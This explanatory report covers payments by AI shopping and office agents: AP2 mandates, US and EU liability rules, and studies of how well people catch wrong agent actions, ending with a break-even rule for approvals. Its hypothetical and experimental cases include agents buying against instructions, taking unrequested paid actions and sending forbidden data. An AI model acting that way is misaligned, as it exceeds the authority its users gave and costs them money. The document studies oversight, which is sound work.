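The first version of AP2 used different mandates depending on whether the user was present for the purchase. A user who was present signed a Cart Mandate with the exact items, price and destination, and any refund conditions. A user who would be absent signed an Intent Mandate, which could contain product categories, conditions such as refundability, and a "prompt playback", the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language. The Payment Mandate was mainly used to show the card network and issuer that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. According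 to AP2's *Life of a Transaction*, the merchant could read the Intent Mandate and ask the user to come back if it wasn't sure it could fulfill the request.

Version 0.2 is easier for software to enforce because a program can check "this shoe, from this shop, for up to $200" exactly, whereas it would have to interpret a paragraph of English. But neither new mandate has a field for the agent's summary of the request. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still requires the agent to repeat the task back to the user, so somebody would have to store that text separately to use it in a dispute.

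In April 2026, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. At the same time, it published version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the user is away (FIDO Alliance). Mastercard contributed a related system it had developed with Google. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* explains that the system is needed because everyone needs "facts — not guesswork" if something goes wrong.

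FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa would review both contributions and develop them further, so the eventual standard may differ from version 0.2.

### What a signature establishes

In a dispute, AP2 requires the investigator to verify the mandates, recompute the digest of the checkout, and confirm that each receipt belongs to its mandate. If these checks pass, the records are good evidence of what each party agreed to, though how much they help depends on the complaint.

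| Complaint about the sneakers | What the AP2 records can show |
|---|---|
| "The shop charged me $249." | The merchant signed a checkout for $199 |
| "I never approved this." | Whose key signed the approval |
| "They sent a size 8." | The order was for a size 9, but not what was in the box |
| "I asked for running shoes." | The purchase or limits the user signed, but not the original request |

AP2 lets the trusted surface sign with either the user's own key or a key that belongs to the company providing the agent. In the sneaker example, the key that signs the open mandates is labelled "agent-provider-key-1". This signature shows that the company vouched for the user's approval. The company may well have checked a fingerprint first, but it has an interest in the outcome of a dispute about its own agent. A key on the user's device would be better evidence, although even that can't show that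 the user read the screen.

The evidence may also be hard to collect. The merchant and the agent hold the Checkout Mandate, and the payment companies and the agent hold the Payment Mandate. A wallet provider that receives a complaint may therefore have proof of the payment but no list of the items. AP2 describes automatic retrieval as a useful addition, but version 0.2 doesn't include it or set rules on how long to keep the records. The specification doesn't expect the user to supply either mandate, so the user would be wise to save a copy of each.

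### The shirt nobody was supposed to buy

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, August 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A user asks an agent to look for a shirt under $30 but not buy one, and the agent orders a shirt anyway.

When the user complains, the retailer's record shows an order placed through the user's account. The agent company's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows a charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

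This can happen because the user may have connected the agent to the retailer weeks earlier, with an access token that permits purchases. The instruction not to buy reaches only the agent company, so the retailer sees a valid token and fills the order.

Luitel proposes turning each request into limits that other companies can check. For the shirt, the limits might allow the agent to search for 15 minutes, but not to buy anything or pass spending power to another agent. The user would approve the limits, and the agent company would sign them. Every company involved would store the same short-lived reference number for the task, and the retailer would check the limits before accepting an order. The agent company would also keep the original request so that an investigator could check whether the limits matched it.

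AP2 would probably have prevented this purchase if the retailer required it. A merchant that follows AP2 must have a valid Checkout Mandate before it completes an order, and this user never signed one. But if the retailer also accepts ordinary logins with a saved card, the agent can buy the shirt that way. If the user had signed an open mandate for the same shirt last week and it was still valid, the agent could also use that, and every check would pass. AP2 recommends letting open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which makes this less likely.

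A hand-off would also prevent the purchase, provided the agent isn't logged in to a shop that has a saved card.

### The family trip that went wrong

*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes a harder case. A user asks an agent to plan a family vacation for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user authorized every payment, and every company delivered what the agent ordered.

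Better links between the records wouldn't help much here. The linked records would show that the user approved $5,000 and that the agent stayed within that amount. Wagman argues that a signature can't prove that the agent understood the user's preferences or acted in the user's interest.

AP2's standard limits would catch little of this. The date limit in the Payment Mandate refers to the day of the payment, not the day of the flight. The item limit works from a list of specific products, so it could exclude the wrong weekend only if the user had already chosen acceptable flights. No standard limit covers distance from a beach or checked bags. Developers can add new kinds of limits, but must define exactly how software should evaluate each one, which seems feasible for "includes one checked bag per person" but not for "a hotel the children will like."

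If the user had approved each booking, they might have noticed the wrong weekend, because a good approval screen would show the travel dates. They would be less likely to notice the missing bags, unless the screen compared the new offer with the old one. If they approved a booking without noticing the wrong dates, their complaint would be weaker, because the company could point out that the dates were on the screen.

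Wagman wants mandates to include the user's priorities and say when the agent must ask the user first, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That rule would have stopped the flight booking without anyone having to decide what makes a good vacation. She also wants agents to owe their users a duty of loyalty, because a company that earns money from merchants may steer purchases toward them.

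### Who bears the loss in the United States?

According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a June 2026 analysis by the law firm Goodwin, US law is fairly clear about disputes between customers and their banks. The outcome depends on how the agent paid.

| Payment | Law | When the customer is normally bound |
|---|---|---|
| From a consumer's bank account | Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E | The consumer gave the agent the credentials, even if it then exceeded its instructions |
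| By consumer credit card | Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z | The agent had actual, implied or apparent authority |
| Business payment order, or any wire transfer | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

"Apparent authority" means that the customer's conduct gave others good reason to believe the agent could act. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that goes beyond what its user allowed.

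A user who disputes a debit card payment for the shirt is in a weak position because they gave the agent access. Regulation E treats the agent's payments as authorized until the user tells the bank, not just the agent, that the agent no longer has permission.

Credit card users can also dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed, even if the payment was authorized. The card issuer has to investigate, and if it credits the customer, the merchant bears the loss in practice. Someone who lets an agent shop is therefore probably safer with a credit card than a debit card, although returning a purchase may be quicker than disputing the charge.

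Goodwin expects that some customers who simply dislike the agent's choice will claim there was a delivery problem. A merchant with too many disputes may face penalties or lose its payment processor. Large merchants can pass the risk to the agent company by contract, but small ones usually lack the bargaining power.

A firm has less protection than a consumer. If the office agent sends $2,480 to a forged account through the firm's own connection to the bank, and the bank follows the agreed procedure, the firm normally bears the loss. Article 4A makes an exception for orders from outsiders who didn't get their access through the firm. The exception is unlikely to help, because the firm gave the agent access.

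### The user against the agent company

The law is much less clear about whether the agent company owes its user anything. Goodwin says the answer will depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In its example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an unstated condition.

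Wagman writes that no rule decides who should bear the loss when an agent stays within its spending limit but misjudges what the user wants. Her claim seems right for this dispute, but less so for the one with the bank. She suggests asking who could have prevented the mistake most cheaply. When card companies introduced chip cards, they took a similar approach by making whichever party hadn't adopted the chip bear certain fraud losses. She doubts that the companies now writing the standards will settle this themselves, because each would prefer that someone else pay.

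Visa's card network rules require agent companies to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce its limits and keep records. Goodwin points out that a company can follow these rules and still face a claim from a customer. The firm advises payment companies to keep a retrievable record of what the consumer reviewed and authorized, and warns that a voice prompt or checkbox isn't enough.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for proving that a user had delegated authority. But Luitel notes that the bill wouldn't expressly require records that connect across companies. A draft NIST paper from February concentrates on agents inside organizations and leaves consumer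 shopping agents for later.

### Who bears the loss in Europe?

The EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015 applies until the new Payment Services Regulation replaces it. The directive treats a payment as authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The consent can cover a series of payments, so a standing authority is possible in principle.

If the payer denies consenting to a payment, the bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it correctly. The bank's record that someone used the card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day.

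However, payers bear the whole loss if they acted fraudulently, or if they deliberately or through gross negligence broke their duty to protect their credentials. Someone who gives an agent their banking password may therefore have trouble getting a refund. The directive doesn't mention AI agents, and it isn't clear how courts would treat an agent that had permission to pay but exceeded it. The user could say that they never consented to this payment, and the bank could answer that they gave the agent the means to make it. Even so, European consumers have more room to argue than consumers covered by Regulation E.

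If the bank didn't require strong customer authentication, the payer bears no loss from an unauthorized payment unless they acted fraudulently. If the bank did require it, dynamic linking gives the bank evidence that the payer approved a particular amount and payee, but not that they approved the goods.

The directive also gives payers a refund right that could matter for standing authority. It covers authorized payments that the payee initiates, such as some card charges. Payers can ask for a refund within eight weeks if they didn't agree to an exact amount and the charge is more than they could reasonably have expected. A user who had set a $200 limit would struggle to argue that a $199 charge was unexpected. Firms can agree to weaker terms with their banks on several of these points, including the burden of proof, so the Irish office in the earlier example should read its contract.

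### Does it matter who sends the payment?

| | Hand-off | Approve-then-pay | Standing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person decided | To send this payment | To let the agent make this payment | To let the agent pay within limits |
| Best argument for calling the payment unauthorized | Someone else used the login | The agent changed the purchase after approval | The payment broke the limits |
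| Main weakness in that argument | The person sent the payment | The amount matched the approval | The user gave the agent the credential |
| Position against the agent company | Weakest, because the person could have stopped the payment | Stronger if the agent departed from what the screen showed | Depends on the wording of the limits |

The arrangement often matters less in a dispute with a US bank than in a claim against the agent company. Under all three arrangements, the bank can usually treat the payment as authorized, because the customer either sent it or gave the agent the means to send it. In a claim against the agent company, the customer can use the request as evidence of the agent's mistake. For example, a Link customer could do this if they approved a $35 book and the agent ordered a different one, even though Link holds the customer responsible.

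A hand-off helps prevent a wrong payment, but it also makes one harder to contest afterwards. If the manager releases the payment to the forged hosting account, the bank has a clear record of a deliberate payment, and the agent company can argue that the manager had a chance to check it. A hand-off is still worthwhile for a bank transfer, because recovering the money is difficult under any arrangement. It is less obviously worthwhile for a credit card purchase, although the right to dispute goods that never arrive doesn't depend on who placed the order.

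### American Express offers to cover agent errors

American Express announced in April 2026 that it would in future protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's mistake (Kubinec, 2026, *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*). The company would then cover some of the losses that the law does not assign to anyone.

The protection depends on a service called Intent Intelligence, which captures what the customer wants to buy and has the customer confirm it. American Express can use the result to authenticate the customer, authorize the payment and investigate disputes. A second service, still in development at the time of the announcement, would supply details of the cart, which the company could then compare with what the customer confirmed. American Express issues cards, runs the network and signs up merchants, so it can see both sides of a purchase. In October,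 Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026) described an "Intent Intelligence Framework" for verifying the customer's intent before the agent completes a purchase.

The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* set several conditions:

- The customer must have a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent must be registered with American Express and use its developer kit.
- American Express must have received the customer's confirmed intent from the agent.
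- The purchase must deviate from that intent.
- The customer must first start a return with the merchant, where possible.

American Express's protection covers the full charge and other reasonable costs that result directly from the mistake. Customers also keep their ordinary dispute rights. American Express may reject a claim if the intent was subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. It can also change the terms at any time, and it hasn't published them in full.

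For the family trip, the flights would probably qualify for the protection if the confirmed intent gave the dates, and so would the missing bags if it mentioned bags. "A hotel near the beach" might be too vague, while "within a ten-minute walk of the beach" would be much easier to check. If the agent wrote down the wrong weekend and the customer confirmed it without noticing, the purchase would match the intent, so the protection wouldn't seem to apply.

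In the shirt example, the customer never wanted to buy anything, so the agent would have no confirmed purchase intent to send, and the customer can't claim without one. American Express plans to let agents pay only after the customer has approved a purchase, which should stop the agent from getting a payment token. That may not stop an agent from using a card already saved at the shop.

A customer who takes over at the checkout probably couldn't claim either, because the terms cover purchases made by registered agents.

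## How well do people catch a wrong payment?

People miss many wrong payments, and having more people check doesn't always help. On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, but sent them about $900 million. Three people had approved the transaction.

### Three approvals, one misunderstanding

Citibank administered a large loan to Revlon on the lenders' behalf. To pay the interest, Citibank's staff entered the transaction in their loan software as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan. They then had to redirect the principal, about $894 million, to an internal account to keep it from leaving the bank. District Judge Jesse Furman explained in his 2021 opinion how the redirection failed.

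The payment screen had three relevant fields, labeled "principal", "front" and "fund". The bank's manual required staff to enter the internal account in all three, but they entered it only in "principal", which sounds like the right field.

| Person | What he had to go on | Why he didn't catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Maker, a contractor in India | The settings he had entered himself | He thought the "principal" field was enough |
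| Checker, a second contractor in India | The same settings | He thought so too |
| Approver, a Citibank manager in Delaware | An email from the checker saying that the principal would go to the internal account | He had the same belief, and replied that it looked good |

Before releasing the money, the software showed the checker a warning that funds would leave the bank. The warning didn't give the amount. He expected the interest to leave the bank, so he clicked yes to continue. Citibank noticed the mistake the next day.

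This was a stricter form of maker-checker, with two reviewers after the maker. An extra reviewer is most useful if the reviewers tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each of three people misses one wrong payment in five. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only 8 wrong payments in 1,000. If they all misunderstand the screen in the same way, the second and third will catch nothing that the first missed. Each man at Citibank confirmed that the settings matched his own idea of how the software worked, and nobody had to look at the total leaving the bank.

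An office has this same problem if the manager reads only the agent's note, because only the agent has then read the invoice, even though the firm nominally has two checks.

Getting the money back took more than two years. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others kept more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). Those who kept the money argued that Citibank had paid exactly what Revlon owed, and that they had no reason to think a sophisticated bank would make such an error. Furman ruled for them in February 2021, applying a New York rule called discharge for value. The rule sometimes lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment if it settles a real debt and the creditor didn't know about the mistake.

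The Second Circuit disagreed in September 2022. Its three judges ruled unanimously that the lenders couldn't rely on the rule because the debt wasn't due for another three years, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022). The court's opinion, *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), describes the cause as a "ministerial error in administering a computer program". By mid-December, Citibank had settled with all 10 remaining lenders, according to Law360's case page, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

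### $81 trillion instead of $280

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee missed the error, as did a second official assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next day (Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025)). The error became public in February 2025, and Lake (2025), in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, described it as a near miss because no money left the bank.

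A third employee caught the error 90 minutes after it was posted, after noticing a problem with the bank's account balances (Fortune, 2025). The bank took several more hours to reverse it. The first two people had dealt with the transaction itself. This is only one case, but it suggests that checking different information can catch an error that a second look at the same entry would miss.

However, checking account balances wouldn't catch every mistake. An extra $81 trillion is hard to overlook, but when a $2,480 payment goes to a forged account, the firm's balance is still what the manager expects.

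Citigroup told Lake that an $81 trillion payment could not have gone through, and that other controls would have kept the money in the bank. This is plausible, since the entry was between two of the bank's own ledger accounts. But the credit was not Citigroup's only large error. The bank had 10 near misses of at least $1 billion that year and 13 the year before.

### People supervising agents

Neither Citigroup case involved an AI agent. When software proposes the action, reviewers may also have automation bias, which means accepting a machine's suggestion without adequate checking. They may approve a wrong suggestion, or fail to look for a problem because the software hasn't reported one.

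*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with everyday tasks, including spending. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan registered the main analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

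One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and approved 94.1% of those the task required. Twelve approved $12 of travel insurance that nobody had asked for, and 11 approved a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants spent about 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or roughly eight seconds per decision.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers would welcome, and some may have wanted the insurance. Excluding the phone call, the group blocked about 68% of the unrequested actions. They were also not spending their own money, which may have made them more generous.

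A second group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending or deleting. Most chose "ask me" for spending, and when the agent asked, 19 of 31 people approved the insurance and 19 of 31 approved the lounge pass. The group blocked only about 40% of all unrequested actions, and nearly all the rest went ahead because a person had approved them. Its participants still felt as much in control as those in the other groups. Yan later added some people to this group without random assignment, which slightly weakens the comparison.

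Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, had 22 people watch an agent use websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden fees and pre-ticked boxes. Supervision helped the agent avoid more of these traps than it did alone. But the participants tended to follow what the agent was doing and overlook the rest of the page. Thirteen said they had to guess why it made its choices. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product, but didn't know.

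That study used agents from early 2025, which were much less capable than current ones. Watching an agent and a web page at the same time is probably still about as difficult. A hand-off avoids part of that difficulty because the manager looks at one finished payment instead of following every click.

### Confident and wrong

Reviewers often can't tell when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden error. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee correct code.

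Participants found and fixed the error in 28 of the 71 tasks that contained one, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager who feels sure about a payment may therefore be no more likely to be right than one who has doubts.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. If the same holds for payments, a reviewer who knows the suppliers would be a better choice than one who has used AI agents a lot.

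Like code, a supplier payment can pass every automatic check, including the one on the payee's name, and still be wrong. The comparison is limited, because an error in code can take much longer to find than a changed account number.

### What a 97% approval rate means

The largest published figures on approval come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user before it runs a command or changes a file. In March 2026, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these requests. By August, the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests that many users approve requests without reading them.

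They may well do so, but the rate alone can't show it. Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 payments and 10 of them are wrong.

| Manager | Sound payments approved | Wrong payments approved | Approval rate | Wrong payments caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything and makes no mistakes | 990 of 990 | 0 of 10 | 99% | 100% |
| Approves everything unread | 990 of 990 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses 30 sound payments over trivial details | 960 of 990 | 10 of 10 | 97% | 0% |

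The approval rates of the perfect manager and the careless one differ by a single percentage point, and the manager with the lowest approval rate catches no wrong payments. The useful measures are the share of wrong payments a manager catches and the share of sound payments the manager refuses. A firm can't calculate the first from its approval log, because the log doesn't show which approved payments were wrong.

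To measure how often people catch errors, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is much better evidence of careless approval than the 97%. But it probably overstates the problem for payments, because the testers worked in a test environment where a bad command could not harm them, whereas a manager releases the firm's own money. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change that replaces most requests to users with automated checks.

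Those checks stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 that the software missed, about 5%, compared with about 15% of the ones it caught. The commands that got past the software were apparently harder for people to catch too. If the same is true of payments, a tired manager who reviews payments after a good automated check will catch a smaller share of the wrong payments that remain than the manager's own catch rate suggests.

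In March, Anthropic wrote that its automated checks were no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that users review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

### How habits change with experience

People who have used an agent for longer are less likely to require approval for each action. According to a jc-aiwiki summary of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), new users let Claude Code work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. Users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

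That could be complacency, but the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. Some of the change may also come from people adjusting their settings, since Claude Code originally required approval for each action by default (copy of the report in The Greek Courier, 2026).

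Watching and stepping in works reasonably well for code, because a programmer can usually undo a change. It works less well for payments, because the money may be gone by the time the manager notices a wrong transfer.

In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), people who work in software described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. The researchers warn against treating a long run of approvals as a sign of growing trust, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work.

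### A real approval of a wrong payment

Reviewers sometimes approve a payment to a criminal even when they are fully attentive. In authorized push payment fraud, a fraudster deceives the victim about who will receive the money or what it is for, and the victim then sends it. UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, counted about 186,000 such cases in 2024, with losses of £450.7 million.

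The version that matters most for an office is business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a supplier or senior manager, often from a hacked email account. The FBI received 21,442 complaints about it in 2024, with reported losses of about $2.77 billion, or roughly $129,000 per complaint. These figures include some cases in which nobody at the victim's firm approved the transfer.

These figures count only frauds that succeeded and were reported. They leave out forged invoices that people recognized and threw away, so we can't calculate a catch rate from them. They do show that a genuine approval, from the right person using their own login, is weak evidence that the payment is correct.

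Many of these victims, like the manager with the forged hosting invoice, needed information the fraudster didn't control, such as the record of earlier payments. Looking harder at the same screen wouldn't have helped them.

### Conditions under which review works

Catch rates range across studies from under 14% in Anthropic's test to about 76% in the best case below, so the conditions of the review clearly matter. Four conditions that come up often are better information, fewer requests, more time and regular tests with known errors. The evidence is strongest for better information.

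*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each decided on 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one case, the user wanted an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name, but the file contained the individual invoice rows. Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information.

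| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

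Reviewers with the fullest information caught about three-quarters of the forbidden requests, while those with only a description caught fewer than half. Most of the gain came from having the facts. The further gain from organizing them was small enough that it could be due to chance. The facts came from software that recorded what the agent did, not from the agent's own account.

With better information, reviewers took about twice as long, found the work more demanding and refused slightly more legitimate requests. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests whether or not the facts were organized for them.

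Kodathala and colleagues used language models as approvers, so this result from human volunteers is more relevant to a manager. The groups were small, though, and half the requests were bad. A manager who sees one wrong payment in several hundred will probably be less alert.

A clearer display may also make people overconfident. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) for an interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster but increased their false confidence.

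The evidence for sending fewer requests is mixed. Anthropic's testers became much worse after 50 requests, which is consistent with fatigue, although people with long sessions may have differed in other ways. In Yan's study, a third group had software that handled the safest actions and asked about only 10 of the 18. All seven unrequested actions were among those 10, but this group blocked 53.9% of them, no better than the people who had to approve everything. Eighteen quick decisions may be too few to tire anyone. Some people may also have assumed the software had already dealt with anything serious. Cutting the number of requests seems sensible for a manager who gets dozens a day, but it's unlikely to help much if each remaining request still shows only a name and an amount.

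The effect of review time is harder to judge. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the error, so the difference doesn't show that slower review finds more. Participants who caught errors also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. In the other study, the 80 volunteers reviewed the organized version faster than the plain log, and no less accurately. Showing reviewers last month's account number would therefore be better than making them wait 30 seconds before the "approve" button works.

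The only direct way for a firm to find out how well its own review works is to plant errors. The agent's operator could occasionally queue a payment with the account number changed to that of another account the firm owns, so the firm loses no money if the reviewer misses it. Someone other than the reviewer has to keep the list of tests and cancel any left over. The reviewer should know that tests happen but not when.

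Tests may also improve the review, though the evidence is limited. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice could explain some or all of that increase. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when an error-free task came in between. If that result holds up in larger studies, one test a year would do little to keep a manager alert.

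A small firm will struggle to measure precisely what share of wrong payments its manager catches. A manager who catches all 20 planted errors could still be missing up to about 14% of such errors in the long run, and the firm's planted errors may be easier to spot than a fraudster's. But 20 tests are enough to reveal a serious problem if the manager catches only three. In that case, the firm would do better to change what its approval page shows than to add a second person who looks at the same page.

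## When should routine spending go ahead without asking?

If people miss many of the wrong payments they review, asking them about every $18 order of printer paper is hard to justify. Wagman argues that approval for every purchase won't last and shouldn't. She calls an agent that needs it each time "a faster checkout button, not an agent". The customer still has to stop and look at a screen, so the agent saves them only the searching and typing.

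Walmart's *Morgan Stanley TMT Conference 2026* (2026), an investor conference transcript, makes a similar case for household shopping. People buy many of the same things every week, and agents could put chores such as restocking laundry detergent "on autopilot". Although Walmart also gains if customers reorder without comparing prices, few people would miss having to restock detergent themselves.

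The argument for asking every time is that it keeps a person answerable for each payment while nobody has settled who bears the loss from an agent's bad judgment. Wagman agrees that this is unsettled and wants the rules set in advance, partly because insurers can price a risk once it is clear who carries it. Until the rules are set, a customer who lets an agent buy without asking may be taking on losses that no company has agreed to cover.

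Liability is a weak reason to ask for approval, because approval doesn't shift much of the loss to anyone else. A US bank can usually treat the payment as authorized whether or not the customer approved it, and a customer who approved a wrong purchase has a weaker claim against the agent company. In an office, approval helps show whom to ask about a payment, but a manager who sets a $300 limit is answerable for that limit too. A better reason to ask is that the person may stop a wrong payment, and a firm can weigh that benefit against the trouble of asking.

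### Where the companies stand

Most of the large companies expect customers to delegate more, but they have started with approval.

OpenAI requires a security check for every purchase with ChatGPT Wallet. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, quotes the company as expecting users "over time" to delegate purchases entirely, within spending limits, categories or time periods, but the statement gives no date. Claude Duet, an Anthropic agent released as a preview in October, also buys things only with the user's approval, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026).

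When Stripe launched Link's wallet for agents, Hill wrote that people had to review each request for now, and that Stripe planned to let them set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without further approval. In September, FinWave Japan's *Stripeのデジタルウォレット「Link」、MetaのAI「Muse」の代理決済に対応* (2026) still described people approving each purchase by Meta's agent Muse in the chat. About 200 agents were using Link by October, according to Konrad (2026), in *Data*, so a change to its approval rules would affect many products at once. Businesses that issue their own cards through Stripe can already set limits in advance.

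Visa's product chief, Jack Forestell, said in June that he expected a person to approve most purchases at first. *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports his view that after a thousand approvals, the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" Visa plans to offer spending limits, approval steps and lists of approved merchants. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* reported that Visa and OpenAI didn't yet know exactly what users would see, and that the same system might later pay business invoices. The wallet OpenAI launched five months later, with Visa as a partner, fits Forestell's expectation that people would approve most purchases at first.

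Of these companies, Walmart has gone furthest for shoppers, at least in what it has announced. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced "Agent Profiles" on October 21. Customers will register each AI assistant separately in their Walmart account, so its purchases appear apart from their own. They will be able to require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy on its own up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. Walmart compares this to adding an authorized user to a credit card. *Walmart welcomes external AI agents* (James, 2026) reported that the feature was due within a month, but no launch seems to have been reported by the end of November.

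### A break-even rule

Whether a review is worthwhile depends on four numbers:

- p, the chance that the payment is wrong
- q, the chance that the reviewer notices if it is
- L, the loss if a wrong payment goes through
- c, the cost of one review

Without a review, the average loss per payment is p × L. With a review, the share of wrong payments that the reviewer misses still gets through, so the average loss is p × (1 − q) × L, plus the cost c. The review therefore prevents an average loss of p × q × L, and the agent should ask when

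p × q × L > c.

Suppose one payment in 200 is wrong (p = 0.5%) and the manager catches 60% of those, about the same share as people caught in Yan's study when they had to approve every action. A review takes three minutes of a manager's time at $40 an hour, so c is $2. The break-even loss is $2 ÷ (0.005 × 0.6), or about $667.

If a wrong payment loses the full amount, reviewing the $2,480 hosting invoice prevents an average loss of $7.44, well above the $2 the review costs. Reviewing an $18 paper order prevents an average loss of about 5 cents, so the agent should place it without asking.

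If a flood of requests makes the manager careless and q falls to 20%, the break-even rises to $2,000. The hosting invoice is then only barely worth reviewing, at $2.48 for a $2 review. Asking about paper can therefore make the review of the hosting invoice worse. Take a month with 95 paper orders and five invoices of $2,480:

| What the agent asks about | Share of wrong payments caught | Cost of reviews | Average loss prevented |
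|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 payments, and the manager stays careful | 60% | $200 | $42 |
| All 100 payments, and the manager gets careless | 20% | $200 | $14 |
| Only the five invoices | 60% | $10 | $37 |

The evidence that fewer requests make people more careful is mixed, but the case for skipping approval of the paper orders doesn't depend on it. Even if the manager never got tired, reviewing those orders would cost another $190 and prevent about $5 of losses.

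### How far to trust the numbers

The $667 is only an illustration, and the result changes a lot with the inputs.

| Situation | p | q | c | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.5% | 60% | $2 | $667 |
| A supplier the firm has never paid | 5% | 60% | $2 | $67 |
| A familiar supplier, with the same account and amount as last month | 0.05% | 60% | $2 | $6,667 |
| A shopper who gives a request a quick glance | 0.5% | 20% | $0.10 | $100 |

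A single threshold for all payments is therefore crude. Under the third row, even the hosting invoice could be paid without review if software outside the agent has confirmed that nothing has changed. A $667 threshold would also let through a $500 payment to a stranger.

The last row is a partial answer to Wagman. A tap on a phone takes very little time, so requiring one at checkout can still be worthwhile for a $150 pair of headphones. But a shopper who spends less time on each request will probably catch fewer mistakes, which offsets some of the benefit.

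Firms will find p, the share of payments that are wrong, the hardest number to estimate. If a firm checks 300 past payments and finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would put the break-even at $333. A rate of 0.1% would put it at $3,333. The firm can estimate q by planting errors and counting how many reviewers catch, and c by timing some reviews.

L is the amount the firm would lose, which can be less than the price. If the firm can return goods or dispute a card charge and usually gets half its money back, the break-even price doubles to about $1,333. For an instant bank transfer, L is usually the whole amount.

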